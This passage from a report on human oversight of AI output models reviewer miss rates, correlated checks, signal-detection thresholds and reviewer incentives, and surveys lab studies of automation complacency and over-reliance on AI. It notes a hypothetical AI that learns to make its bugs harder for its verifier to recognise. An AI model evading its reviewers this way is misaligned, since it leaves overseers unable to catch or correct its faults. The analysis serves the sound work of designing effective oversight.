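If one reviewer misses too much, an organisation can add another, but SPAR-H limits how much an analyst can assume this helps. If a checker's miss would be the third error in a sequence, the analyst must assume at least moderate dependence on earlier errors, and if it would be the fourth, at least high dependence. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faults when working alone, and the AI's fault counts as the first error. Independent reviewers would let through 0.8% of faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Under SPAR-H's rule, they would let through at least 3.8% (0.2 × 0.314 × 0.6), nearly five times as many. Another nuclear method, which uses decision trees to estimate errors of diagnosis, is stricter. Its general rule is to count only the single most certain opportunity for recovery, especially if there is less than an hour to act.

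Gooen makes the same point about AI systems in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Modeling Approaches*. He returns to the example of three checks that each stop 90% of threats, which would let 0.1% past all three if they failed independently. He then supposes that shared weaknesses let 5% through instead. The remaining risk would be 50 times what the organisation calculated, a ratio he calls the correlation tax.

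The three independent layers would cut the deployer's expected damage from $1,000 per release to $1, and the correlated ones would cut it to $50. That is still a 95% reduction, but a single layer would have cut the damage to $100, so the two extra layers only halve what remains. The 5% combined miss rate behind the $50 is invented. When each layer misses 10%, the combined rate can be at most 10%, so the tax can be at most 100.

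Gooen also gives a formula for the number of layers needed to reach a target, but his examples don't follow from it. He says it takes 7 layers that are each 90% effective, with a correlation of 0.5, to let through only 0.1% of threats. His formula gives 12. At a correlation of 0.8 it gives 35, whereas he says "15+ (or impossible)". A more serious problem is that the formula treats correlated layers as weaker independent ones, which implies that enough layers can reach any target. But if no reviewer can see 5% of the faults, adding reviewers can't bring the organisation's miss rate below 5%.

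The page is more useful for its test of whether two checks are independent, which compares the second check's miss rate on cases the first check missed with its usual miss rate. An organisation could run this test with faults from its AI and faults from other sources. It would need many of them, because Gooen advises distrusting correlation estimates from fewer than 1,000 test cases.

When an AI component prepares the information a reviewer sees, the reviewer depends on what it chose to include. This dependence is easier to remove than a shared blind spot. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Types of Entanglement*, Gooen compares such a component to a clerk who summarises a case for a superior. Even if the clerk is honest, the superior sees only what the clerk thought important. If the summary leaves out a key detail, everyone who relies on it will miss it.

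Suppose the deployer writes a summary of each release and the engineer reads only that. If the summary omits the faulty change in 40% of buggy releases, the engineer misses all of those and, as usual, 20% of the rest. The miss rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52%. Gooen's remedy is to give verifiers the raw inputs. But the summary was presumably written because reading the whole release takes too long, and an engineer who skims 4,000 lines of code may do no better than one who reads an incomplete summary.

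Dependence can also grow over time, even if the reviewer never changes. Gooen warns of a feedback loop in which an agent learns what its verifier approves. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 releases, 100 are buggy and the engineer can recognise 80 of those. The organisation then retrains the AI on the engineer's rejections, which removes nine tenths of the recognisable bugs but none of the others. The AI now produces 28 buggy releases per 2,000, and the engineer catches 8. The fault rate has fallen from 5% to 1.4%, but the miss rate has risen from 20% to 71%. The same 20 bugs still get through, at a cost of $200 per release.

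The organisation could mistake the fall in rejected bugs, from 80 to 8, for a tenfold improvement in safety. The harm hasn't changed, because the retraining removed only bugs that the engineer would have caught anyway. If the AI instead learned to make bugs harder to recognise, the harm could rise while rejections fell.

Dependence can also be helpful. Gooen describes pairing a lenient checker with a strict one, so that each tends to catch what the other lets through. The SPAR-H equations can't represent this because they never give a miss rate below the baseline.

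### Telling good from bad, and deciding when to reject

A reviewer can have a high miss rate for two reasons. Buggy and sound releases may look the same to the reviewer, or the buggy ones may look a bit suspicious but the reviewer rejects only when very suspicious. Signal detection theory, developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates these two causes.

Imagine that each release gives the engineer an impression of how suspicious it is, and write this as a score, x. For sound releases, the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For buggy releases, they follow the same curve centred on a higher number, d' ("d-prime"). The larger d' is, the less the curves overlap and the better the engineer can tell the releases apart. The engineer rejects any release with a score above a threshold, c. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve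 that lies below z, the two error rates are:

m = Φ(c − d')

f = 1 − Φ(c)

Raising the threshold increases the miss rate and lowers the false rejection rate. Only a higher d' can lower both.

Where should the threshold be? Let q be the fault rate that the engineer believes in, which may differ from the true rate, p. The engineer should reject a release when the expected damage from approving it exceeds the expected cost of blocking it. A score of x is exp(d'x − d'²/2) times as likely to come from a buggy release as from a sound one, so the rule is to reject if:

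q × D × exp(d'x − d'²/2) > (1 − q) × C

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold:

c = d'/2 + (1/d') × ln[(1 − q)C / (qD)]

Now let d' be 2. If the engineer correctly believes that 5% of releases are buggy, (1 − q)C is $475 and qD is $1,000. The ratio is 0.475, its logarithm is −0.744, and the threshold is 1 − 0.372 = 0.628. The miss rate is therefore Φ(−1.372), or 8.5%, and the false rejection rate is 26.5%. Missed bugs cost $85 per release and wrong blocks cost $126, so the total expected harm is $211 per release.

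The next table repeats the calculation for engineers who are wrong about the AI. The true fault rate is 5% in every row.

| Believed fault rate | Threshold | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.80 | 42% | 3.6% | $439 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 8.5% | 26.5% | $211 |
| 50% | −0.84 | 0.2% | 80% | $383 |

The trusting engineer and the suspicious one are equally good at telling bugs from sound code, but both set the wrong threshold for blocking a release, which roughly doubles the harm. Both still do better than no review, which costs $1,000, but the suspicious one is not far from a policy of blocking every release, which costs $475 in wasted work. If a wrong block costs $5,000 instead of $500, the suspicious engineer leaves about $1,850 of expected harm, and the organisation would be better off without a reviewer.

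This gives calibrated trust a more precise meaning, which differs slightly from the usual definition. The engineer's belief about the AI should match its reliability, but how often to rely on it also depends on the stakes. An engineer with the right belief rejects about 30% of all releases from an AI that is right 95% of the time. Rejecting only 5%, to match the AI's error rate, would be far too lenient because a missed bug costs 40 times as much as a wrong block.

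The formula also shows why correcting a reviewer's beliefs may not be enough. The threshold depends on the combination of the costs and the believed fault rate. An engineer might know that 5% of releases are buggy but treat each wrong block as if it cost $5,200, because their manager complains loudly about delays. That engineer will behave almost exactly like one who believes the fault rate is 0.5%.

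To calibrate case by case, the engineer needs information about each release. In the earlier example, 20% of payment releases were buggy, compared with 1.25% of the others. If the engineer sets a separate threshold for each group, the miss rate is 1.6% for payment releases and 25% for the others. The average harm falls from $211 to $144 per release, even though the engineer's d' within each group is still 2. The engineer could use a confidence score from the AI in the same way, if the score is accurate.

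In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods used signal detection theory to model an automated alarm and the person who responds to it as two detectors in sequence, each with its own threshold. The alarm setting that works best for the machine alone is generally not the best for the pair, because a sensitive alarm catches more but also gives a busy person more to check. Similarly, in selective review, a team that tunes its filter to catch nearly every suspicious output may send its reviewer more cases than one person can read.

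In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2025), Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied the theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Their distinction between sensitivity and response bias (d' and the threshold, in the terms used here) matters for choosing a remedy. A warning that the AI makes mistakes will probably shift the threshold, so the reviewer catches more faults but also blocks more good work. Better evidence about each output can raise d'. Unfairness may be especially hard to spot one output at a time, because the rejection of a loan application often looks unfair only next to a similar application that the system accepted.

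### A better AI raises the miss rate of a sensible reviewer

Suppose the deployer improves, so that 1% of releases are buggy, and the engineer knows it. The best threshold rises to 1.45, and the miss rate rises from 8.5% to 29%. Because bugs are rarer, a mildly suspicious release is much more likely to be a false alarm, so it makes sense for the engineer to let more of them through. Total harm still falls from $211 to $95 per release. A rising miss rate alone is therefore weak evidence that something has gone wrong with the reviewer. The earlier calculation for a better AI left this effect out by keeping m at 20%.

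The model gives a less pessimistic result than Gooen's spiral of complacency and misplaced trust. An engineer who wrongly believes the fault rate is 0.5% will still catch 58% of the bugs. The engineer will therefore catch about one bug every 35 releases, after expecting to catch one every 346. Anyone who keeps count should soon notice the discrepancy and become more suspicious. For the spiral to continue, the engineer has to stop looking properly, not just be too lenient.

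The basic model fails here because it holds d' constant. But d' must depend on effort to some degree, since nobody can recognise a bug in a line they didn't read. The table below gives the expected harm for three values of d', again with a true fault rate of 5%.

| Believed fault rate | d' = 1 | d' = 2 | d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $874 | $439 | $177 |
| 5% | $390 | $211 | $90 |
| 50% | $475 | $383 | $190 |

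Suppose careful reading gives the engineer a d' of 2 and skimming gives 1. Careful reading is worth $179 per release ($390 − $211) to an engineer who correctly believes the rate is 5%. To one who believes it is 0.5%, careful reading appears to be worth only about $35. If it takes $50 of effort, the second engineer will skim, even if they care about the firm's losses as much as the firm does. The real harm is then $874, which is hardly better than with no review. Overtrust therefore both raises the threshold and removes the reason to read carefully.

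Other assumptions are also doubtful. Suspicion may not follow two bell curves of equal width, and a reviewer's threshold may drift during the day. More seriously, using a single d' ignores large differences in how visible faults are. If an attacker makes malicious code look just like sound code, d' for that code is zero, and the engineer rejects it only as often as sound code, which is 26.5% of the time in the well-calibrated case.

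### Paying someone to look for rare faults

So far the engineer has cared about the damage as much as the firm does. Most reviewers don't pay for the outages they fail to prevent, so the firm has to give them some other reason to read carefully. As the AI's faults grow rarer, it costs more to pay someone to keep looking for them, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox.

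A simple contract shows how this can happen. Careful reading costs the engineer $20 more in effort (e) than skimming and catches 80% of bugs, while skimming catches none. The firm learns only whether a bug reached production, not how carefully the engineer read. It can withhold a bonus but can't fine anyone, so it pays a bonus (w) for each release in which no bug reaches production.

An engineer who reads carefully gets the bonus with probability 1 − pm, and one who skims gets it with probability 1 − p. Careful reading is worth the effort only if the difference in expected pay is at least e:

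w × p(1 − m) ≥ e, so w ≥ e / [p(1 − m)]

The rarer the bugs, the larger the bonus the firm must offer for careful review. When bugs are rare, a reviewer who skims nearly always gets the bonus too, so it must be very large before the small extra chance of losing it makes careful review worthwhile.

| Fault rate | Bonus per clean release | Expected pay per release | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
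| 5% | $500 | $495 | $800 |
| 2% | $1,250 | $1,245 | $320 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $2,495 | $160 |
| 0.5% | $5,000 | $4,995 | $80 |

Motivating the engineer to review carefully costs more as the review becomes less valuable. Under this contract, and ignoring wrong blocks, careful review stops being worthwhile once the fault rate drops below about 3.9%. If the firm could watch the engineer read and pay just the $20, review would be worthwhile down to 0.125%. Between those two rates, careful review is worth more than $20, but motivating the engineer to do it costs more than it is worth. The firm might then do better to let the AI's output through unreviewed, or even to have the engineer write the release, because it can easily tell if the engineer hasn't written anything.

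The result depends heavily on what the firm can observe and when it pays. Suppose it offers one bonus per 100 releases, payable if none of them causes trouble. An engineer who skims all 100 is much more likely to miss at least one bug, so the bonus distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones far better. The expected pay per release falls from $495 to about $20 at a fault rate of 5%, and from $4,995 to about $61 at 0.5%. This works only if bugs are discovered after the batch is finished. An engineer who learns of a missed bug on the tenth release has already lost the bonus and has no financial reason to read the other 90.

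Fines would also help, if the law and the labour market allowed them, and so would paying for catches instead of clean releases. The bonus per catch would still have to rise from $500 to $5,000 as the fault rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, but the firm would pay it less often, so the expected cost would stay at $20 per release. But somebody must confirm that each catch is real. With $5,000 at stake, the engineer has a strong incentive to report trivial problems as serious bugs, and perhaps to avoid reporting whatever causes the bugs.

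Seeding errors makes faults common again from the reviewer's point of view, and because the firm already knows the right answers, it can reward catches without dispute. In the signal detection model, however, seeding can also lead the reviewer to block too many sound releases. Suppose the true fault rate is 0.5% and the firm seeds enough errors to make it look like 5.5%. An engineer with a d' of 2 who sets the threshold for the apparent rate will miss only 8% of the real bugs but will block 28% of the sound releases. The expected harm from real releases is then $148, compared with $60 for an engineer who uses the true rate and $100 for no review. Seeding would be worthwhile if it raised d' enough by keeping people attentive, or if wrong blocks cost little to undo. Otherwise, a firm could spend money on seeding and end up worse off despite excellent catch rates.

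The contract model also leaves out reasons other than money for working carefully. Many engineers would read the release properly because it is their job, or because they would be embarrassed to have approved an obvious bug. These motives could make the bonus unnecessary, but they could also weaken after a year of reading carefully and finding nothing, and the model can't be used to predict which would happen.

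### Which remedy fits which kind of miss

An organisation whose reviewer misses too many faults can use the false rejection rate to help work out which of these mechanisms is responsible, and so which remedy to try. If the miss rate has risen while the false rejection rate has fallen, the reviewer has probably raised the threshold, and accurate information about the AI's fault rate may bring it back down, unless the reviewer is responding to pressure about delays. If the miss rate has risen and the false rejection rate hasn't fallen, the reviewer has become worse at telling good from bad, and more time or better incentives might help.

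A reviewer whose misses depend on the AI shows a different pattern. They do well on seeded errors that people wrote but, once the AI's own errors are discovered, turn out to have done badly on those. Paying this reviewer more or warning them to be careful will do little. They need evidence that the AI didn't select, such as the raw code or an independent test.

These patterns can overlap, and with few faults the rates will be too noisy to interpret. At a 1% fault rate and 100 reviews a month, an organisation gets about 12 real faults a year, so a 20% miss rate would be hard to tell from a 40% one.

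## Laboratory experiments on people checking automated output

This report has so far assumed miss rates for people reviewing an AI's output. Psychologists have measured such rates since the early 1990s by planting faults in an automated system's output and counting how many faults people miss. The measured miss rates range from under 20% to over 80%. Some of the spread comes from differences in reviewers' skill and in how visible the faults are, but reviewers' other tasks and the system's recent behavior also matter.

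### Simulated cockpits in the 1990s

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment on automation complacency. In four half-hour sessions, 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

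*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 adults in more detail. The simulation produced 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. The routine caught either 14 or 9 of them, which left the person 2 or 7 to find. The researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the routine was not completely reliable. After the first 40 minutes, people whose routine varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose routine had constant reliability still caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up.

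Whether the constant routine caught 14 malfunctions or 9 made no significant difference. This suggests that people stopped checking because the routine behaved predictably, even when it performed badly. But only six people used each version of the constant routine, too few to rule out an effect of reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards complacency, describes another experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

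The result for people with a single task is encouraging for organisations that can afford a dedicated reviewer. An engineer who approves releases between other jobs is more like the participants who had to steer and manage fuel at the same time. Removing some of the engineer's other jobs might lower the miss rate more than another warning about the AI, since the participants in the 1992 experiment had already received a warning.

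Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), they tested 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do, and the other half relied on the instruments alone. The group without the computer did better, even though the computer was very reliable. People with the computer missed events that it did not flag (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

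In the research Skitka reports in *Automation*, people with and without the aid faced the same events, so the aided group's omission errors came from having the aid rather than from general inattention. When the aid worked properly, however, people who had it did modestly better than those who didn't.

An aid can therefore help or hurt overall, depending partly on how often it fails. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70–75% reliability, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. This is only a rough guide, because Skitka and colleagues' aid was very reliable and people still did worse with it. The threshold should also depend on how well people do without help, since an aid that is right 75% of the time can do little to improve the accuracy of someone who is already right 95% of the time.

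### Rare targets and divided attention

People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also tended to stop searching sooner when tools were rare, often before they had time to find one.

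The signal detection model predicts a similar rise, but giving up early is a different problem because it leaves the reviewer with less evidence. Even a reviewer who distrusts the AI may give up early after a long run of sound outputs.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought the two lines of aviation research together in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. A busy person gives less attention to whatever the automation is handling, and may not look at the information that would reveal a fault, or may look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

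A training course is therefore unlikely to fix a high miss rate. More recent experiments suggest that some improvement is possible, at least when people can see the results of their own decisions.

### Thirty-six people overseeing a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory experiment closest to the case of the engineer who reviews a code deployer. In it, 36 people worked on six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

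Participants readily identified the visible defects. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they left 43 (61%) unresolved. In 4 of the 43, they recognised the problem but failed to fix it. A reviewer who only had to approve or reject the code could have stopped those 4, so the miss rate for approval review would be closer to 55%.

Few of the failures came from people approving the code without looking at it. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. In 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they investigated a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In 5 of the 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

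One task shows how specific a useful check has to be. The agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. The supplied example didn't reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should be zero. Participants caught this defect 75% of the time but caught the defect in another task only 8% of the time. An average miss rate for AI-written code therefore depends heavily on which faults the AI makes.

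Participants had little idea when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect. An organisation that asked reviewers to escalate releases they felt unsure about would therefore catch few of their mistakes.

A firm would also struggle to tell from the outside which reviewers were checking properly. The researchers recorded typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart activity. The amount of typing and cursor movement didn't distinguish participants who resolved the defects from those who missed them, so a firm that rewarded visible activity could easily reward the wrong reviewers. Neither gaze nor heart activity distinguished them reliably. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they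 recognised and 5.8 on those they missed, although some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code. Those who resolved a defect also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Skill made a large difference. Self-described beginners missed 83% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 61% and advanced programmers 43%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are imprecise. Experience with AI agents, unlike experience with Python, had no detectable effect.

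Participants also improved after seeing the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they left unresolved fell from 72% in the first round to 49% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defects. One participant said that a failure after the first round made them suspect a trap. The improvement could also have come from practice, since there was no comparison group that didn't see its results.

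A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer could lose most of the added alertness after a single correct output.

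The study has no group that wrote the code without the agent, so it can't show whether replacing the agent with a person would have produced fewer defects. The participants might also have forgotten the refunds if they had written the code themselves.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people working alone. Their participants answered seven puzzles, each with an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers gave some participants a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and secretly instructed it to give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the appealing wrong answer to the rest. Participants were free not to consult it or to ignore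 what it said.

In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%) than people without it (65%).

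The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. People without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same appealing answer the chatbot was instructed to give. The experiment therefore builds in a strong correlation between the chatbot's errors and people's own. People with access to the chatbot got 68.5% wrong when it was set up to give a wrong answer, about 14 percentage points more than people working alone, and 29% wrong when it was set up to give the right one.

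Averaging those two figures gives an overall error rate of about 49% for people with access to the chatbot. People alone were wrong 54% of the time, and the chatbot alone would have been wrong 50% of the time. So people made fewer errors with the chatbot than without it, even though they often surrendered to it, but they did only about one percentage point better than if they had accepted all its answers.

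Suppose a more accurate chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer with the miss and false rejection rates from this experiment checks every answer. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer would catch one of the 5 wrong ones and replace about 7 of the 95 right ones with wrong answers. Errors would rise from 5 to about 11, so a 7% false rejection rate can matter more than an 80% miss rate. If every error does equal damage, this reviewer helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because it assumes that people would override a good chatbot as often as they overrode this one.

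The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people, some of whom had 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). They followed its right answers less often with the limit (67%, compared with 80%), though some of them may have run out of time. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well people told good advice from bad. But in the raw figures, people with the limit followed wrong answers about as often as right ones, so there is little sign that they could tell the difference.

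In the third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group was better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They overrode 42% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones, compared with 20% and 12% in the group without rewards or feedback.

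That result is more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions, though the reviewers still let through 58% of the wrong answers they saw. The experiment also doesn't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. This matters because a firm can pay its reviewers more, but it often can't tell them whether their last decision was right, since an approved bug might take months to surface.

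The reward and feedback also helped when people worked without the chatbot. On the one puzzle each person had to solve alone, accuracy was 64% in the rewarded group and 42% in the unrewarded group. With the chatbot available, it was 63% and 50%. The chatbot, which was right half of the time, therefore improved accuracy in the unrewarded group, but the rewarded group would have done just as well without it.

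### Measured rates to use in the calculation

The table lists the rates measured in the 1992 cockpit experiment, the coding-agent study and the puzzle experiments. In the coding-agent study, a miss is a silent defect that the participant left unresolved. The puzzle rates cover only cases in which the person consulted the chatbot.

| Task | People and conditions | Miss rate | False rejection rate |
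|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit monitoring | Reliability varies, after 40 minutes | Under 20% | Not reported |
| Coding agent | All participants | 61% | Not reported |
| Coding agent | First round | 72% | Not reported |
| Coding agent | Second round, after seeing results | 49% | Not reported |
| Coding agent | Beginners | 83% | Not reported |
| Coding agent | Advanced programmers | 43% | Not reported |
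| Puzzles | First experiment | 80% | 7% |
| Puzzles | Second experiment, no time limit | 75% | 20% |
| Puzzles | Second experiment, 30 seconds each | 72% | 33% |
| Puzzles | Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 80% | 12% |
| Puzzles | Third experiment, reward and feedback | 58% | 8% |

The earlier examples assumed that the engineer had a 20% miss rate, which looks optimistic next to these figures. At the same illustrative prices, the $300 review breaks even at a miss rate of about 65%. At the coding study's average miss rate of 61%, the review would be worth a net of about $47 per release. Review by advanced programmers would be worth about $224, while review by beginners would lose the firm about $181, because beginners would reduce the expected harm by less than the firm paid them.

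The puzzle rates are a poor estimate of a software reviewer's rates. People chose when to consult the chatbot and may have done so mostly on puzzles they couldn't solve, which would make them worse judges of its answers than someone who reviews everything. The wrong answers were also ones that people find tempting, so the rates are more relevant to an AI whose mistakes resemble the reviewer's own.

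### How the workplace differs

Faults were much more common in these experiments than in most systems an organisation would consider using. The coding agent produced a defect in two of every three tasks and the chatbot was wrong about half the time, whereas the example code deployer is wrong 5% of the time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* says that operators tend to overtrust systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use. When faults are rarer, workplace reviewers should miss a larger share of them, as happened in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers also get fewer reminders that the system can fail.

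Many of the participants were less skilled than professional reviewers. In the coding study, only 7 of the 36 people called themselves advanced. Expertise should lower the miss rate in workplaces, because experts have a better idea of what could go wrong and how to test for it. But it probably won't remove complacency, which researchers have also observed in experts, and experts lose their advantage when they stop checking.

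The stakes were also low, and one participant in the coding study admitted to putting in less effort for this reason. Higher stakes should lower the miss rate, and the effect of only 20 cents with feedback suggests that people can try harder. However, high stakes for the firm won't do much to motivate a reviewer who loses little by missing a fault.

The experiments were short, and the tasks were small. A participant had to understand one Python function, rather than thousands of lines spread over many files, while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. Larger tasks, less supervision and long experience of a system that usually succeeds would all tend to raise the miss rate at work. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their main study, one regular AI user described checking a system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job.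 Long experience could also lower the miss rate if it taught the reviewer where a particular AI tends to fail.

The planted faults could bias the results in either direction. Researchers choose faults that people have some chance of finding but won't spot immediately, and nobody knows how closely these match an AI's natural errors. If most of the code deployer's bugs made an automatic check fail, its reviewer would do much better than the table suggests. But the organisation would hardly need a reviewer for those bugs, and the rest would be more like the silent defects.

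The net effect of these differences depends on the job. An experienced engineer who reviews a few risky releases, with time to test each one, would probably have a lower miss rate than the advanced programmers' 43%. The same engineer could easily have a higher one when approving hundreds of routine releases between other tasks.

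## Experiments on calibrating trust in AI output

Many people in the laboratory experiments accepted faulty output that they could have caught. On average, people working with an AI do worse than the better of the two alone. If they calibrated their trust case by case, they should do at least as well.

### People with an AI against the better of the two alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. They report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

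People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, the AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, but putting a person in charge raised the error rate on one and lowered it on the other. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so the error rate rose from the AI's 27% to 31%. People identifying birds in photographs were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging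 when to overrule the AI.

This finding counts against the idea that an engineer who writes worse code than the AI could still review the AI's code well. It doesn't rule it out, because about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Checking the AI's answer to a yes-or-no question is the same job as finding the answer, whereas spotting a bug can be much easier than writing the program. The experiments also measured accuracy or quality, not harm.

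*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a later version by the same team that AI agents update automatically. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with an AI again did worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals for the old and new estimates overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but more capable AI hasn't closed it. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so some of the data may be wrong.

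Accurate advice does not always improve people's judgment. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a language model correctly identified 90% of false political headlines. Its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, although human fact checks did.

### Measuring whether people rely on the right outputs

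The simplest measure of reliance is how often the reviewer agrees with the AI, but it is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two engineers each review 1,000 releases, 50 of them buggy, and each approves 900.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Buggy releases approved | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Sound releases blocked | 60 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 90% |
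| False rejection rate | 6.3% | 10% |

Engineer B rejects a tenth of the buggy releases and a tenth of the sound ones, the same result B would get by rejecting a tenth of releases at random. Using the earlier figures of $20,000 per bug and $500 per sound release blocked, the expected harm per release is $230 with A and about $948 with B.

Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI isn't a good substitute for measuring their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often, but reported trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

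Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for experiments in which people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines the first, relative AI reliance, as how often people end up right when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It defines the second, relative self-reliance, as how often people end up right when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

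Both measures leave out cases where the reviewer and the AI were both wrong initially, so a reviewer can have perfect scores and a high miss rate. If the AI makes 100 errors and the reviewer alone would have answered only 40 of those cases correctly, a reviewer with perfect self-reliance catches 40 errors and misses 60. Those 60 are correlated failures, which better calibration won't help the reviewer catch.

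*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's results with the best they could have achieved. In cases where the person and the AI disagree, it separates the accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall (reliance loss) from the accuracy lost by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

This invented example applies the method to 100 disagreements over yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 80% of the time in 70 of them and 20% of the time in the other 30. An attentive reviewer could tell the two groups apart.

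- Always following the AI gives 62 right answers, which is the baseline because it beats never following it (38).
- Following the AI only in the group of 70 gives 80 right answers, the best achievable score. Good judgement is therefore worth up to 18 answers.
- An actual reviewer follows the AI 75 times, but 15 of those are in the group where it is usually wrong. This reviewer gets 65 right.
- The best possible score for someone who follows the AI 75 times is 77.

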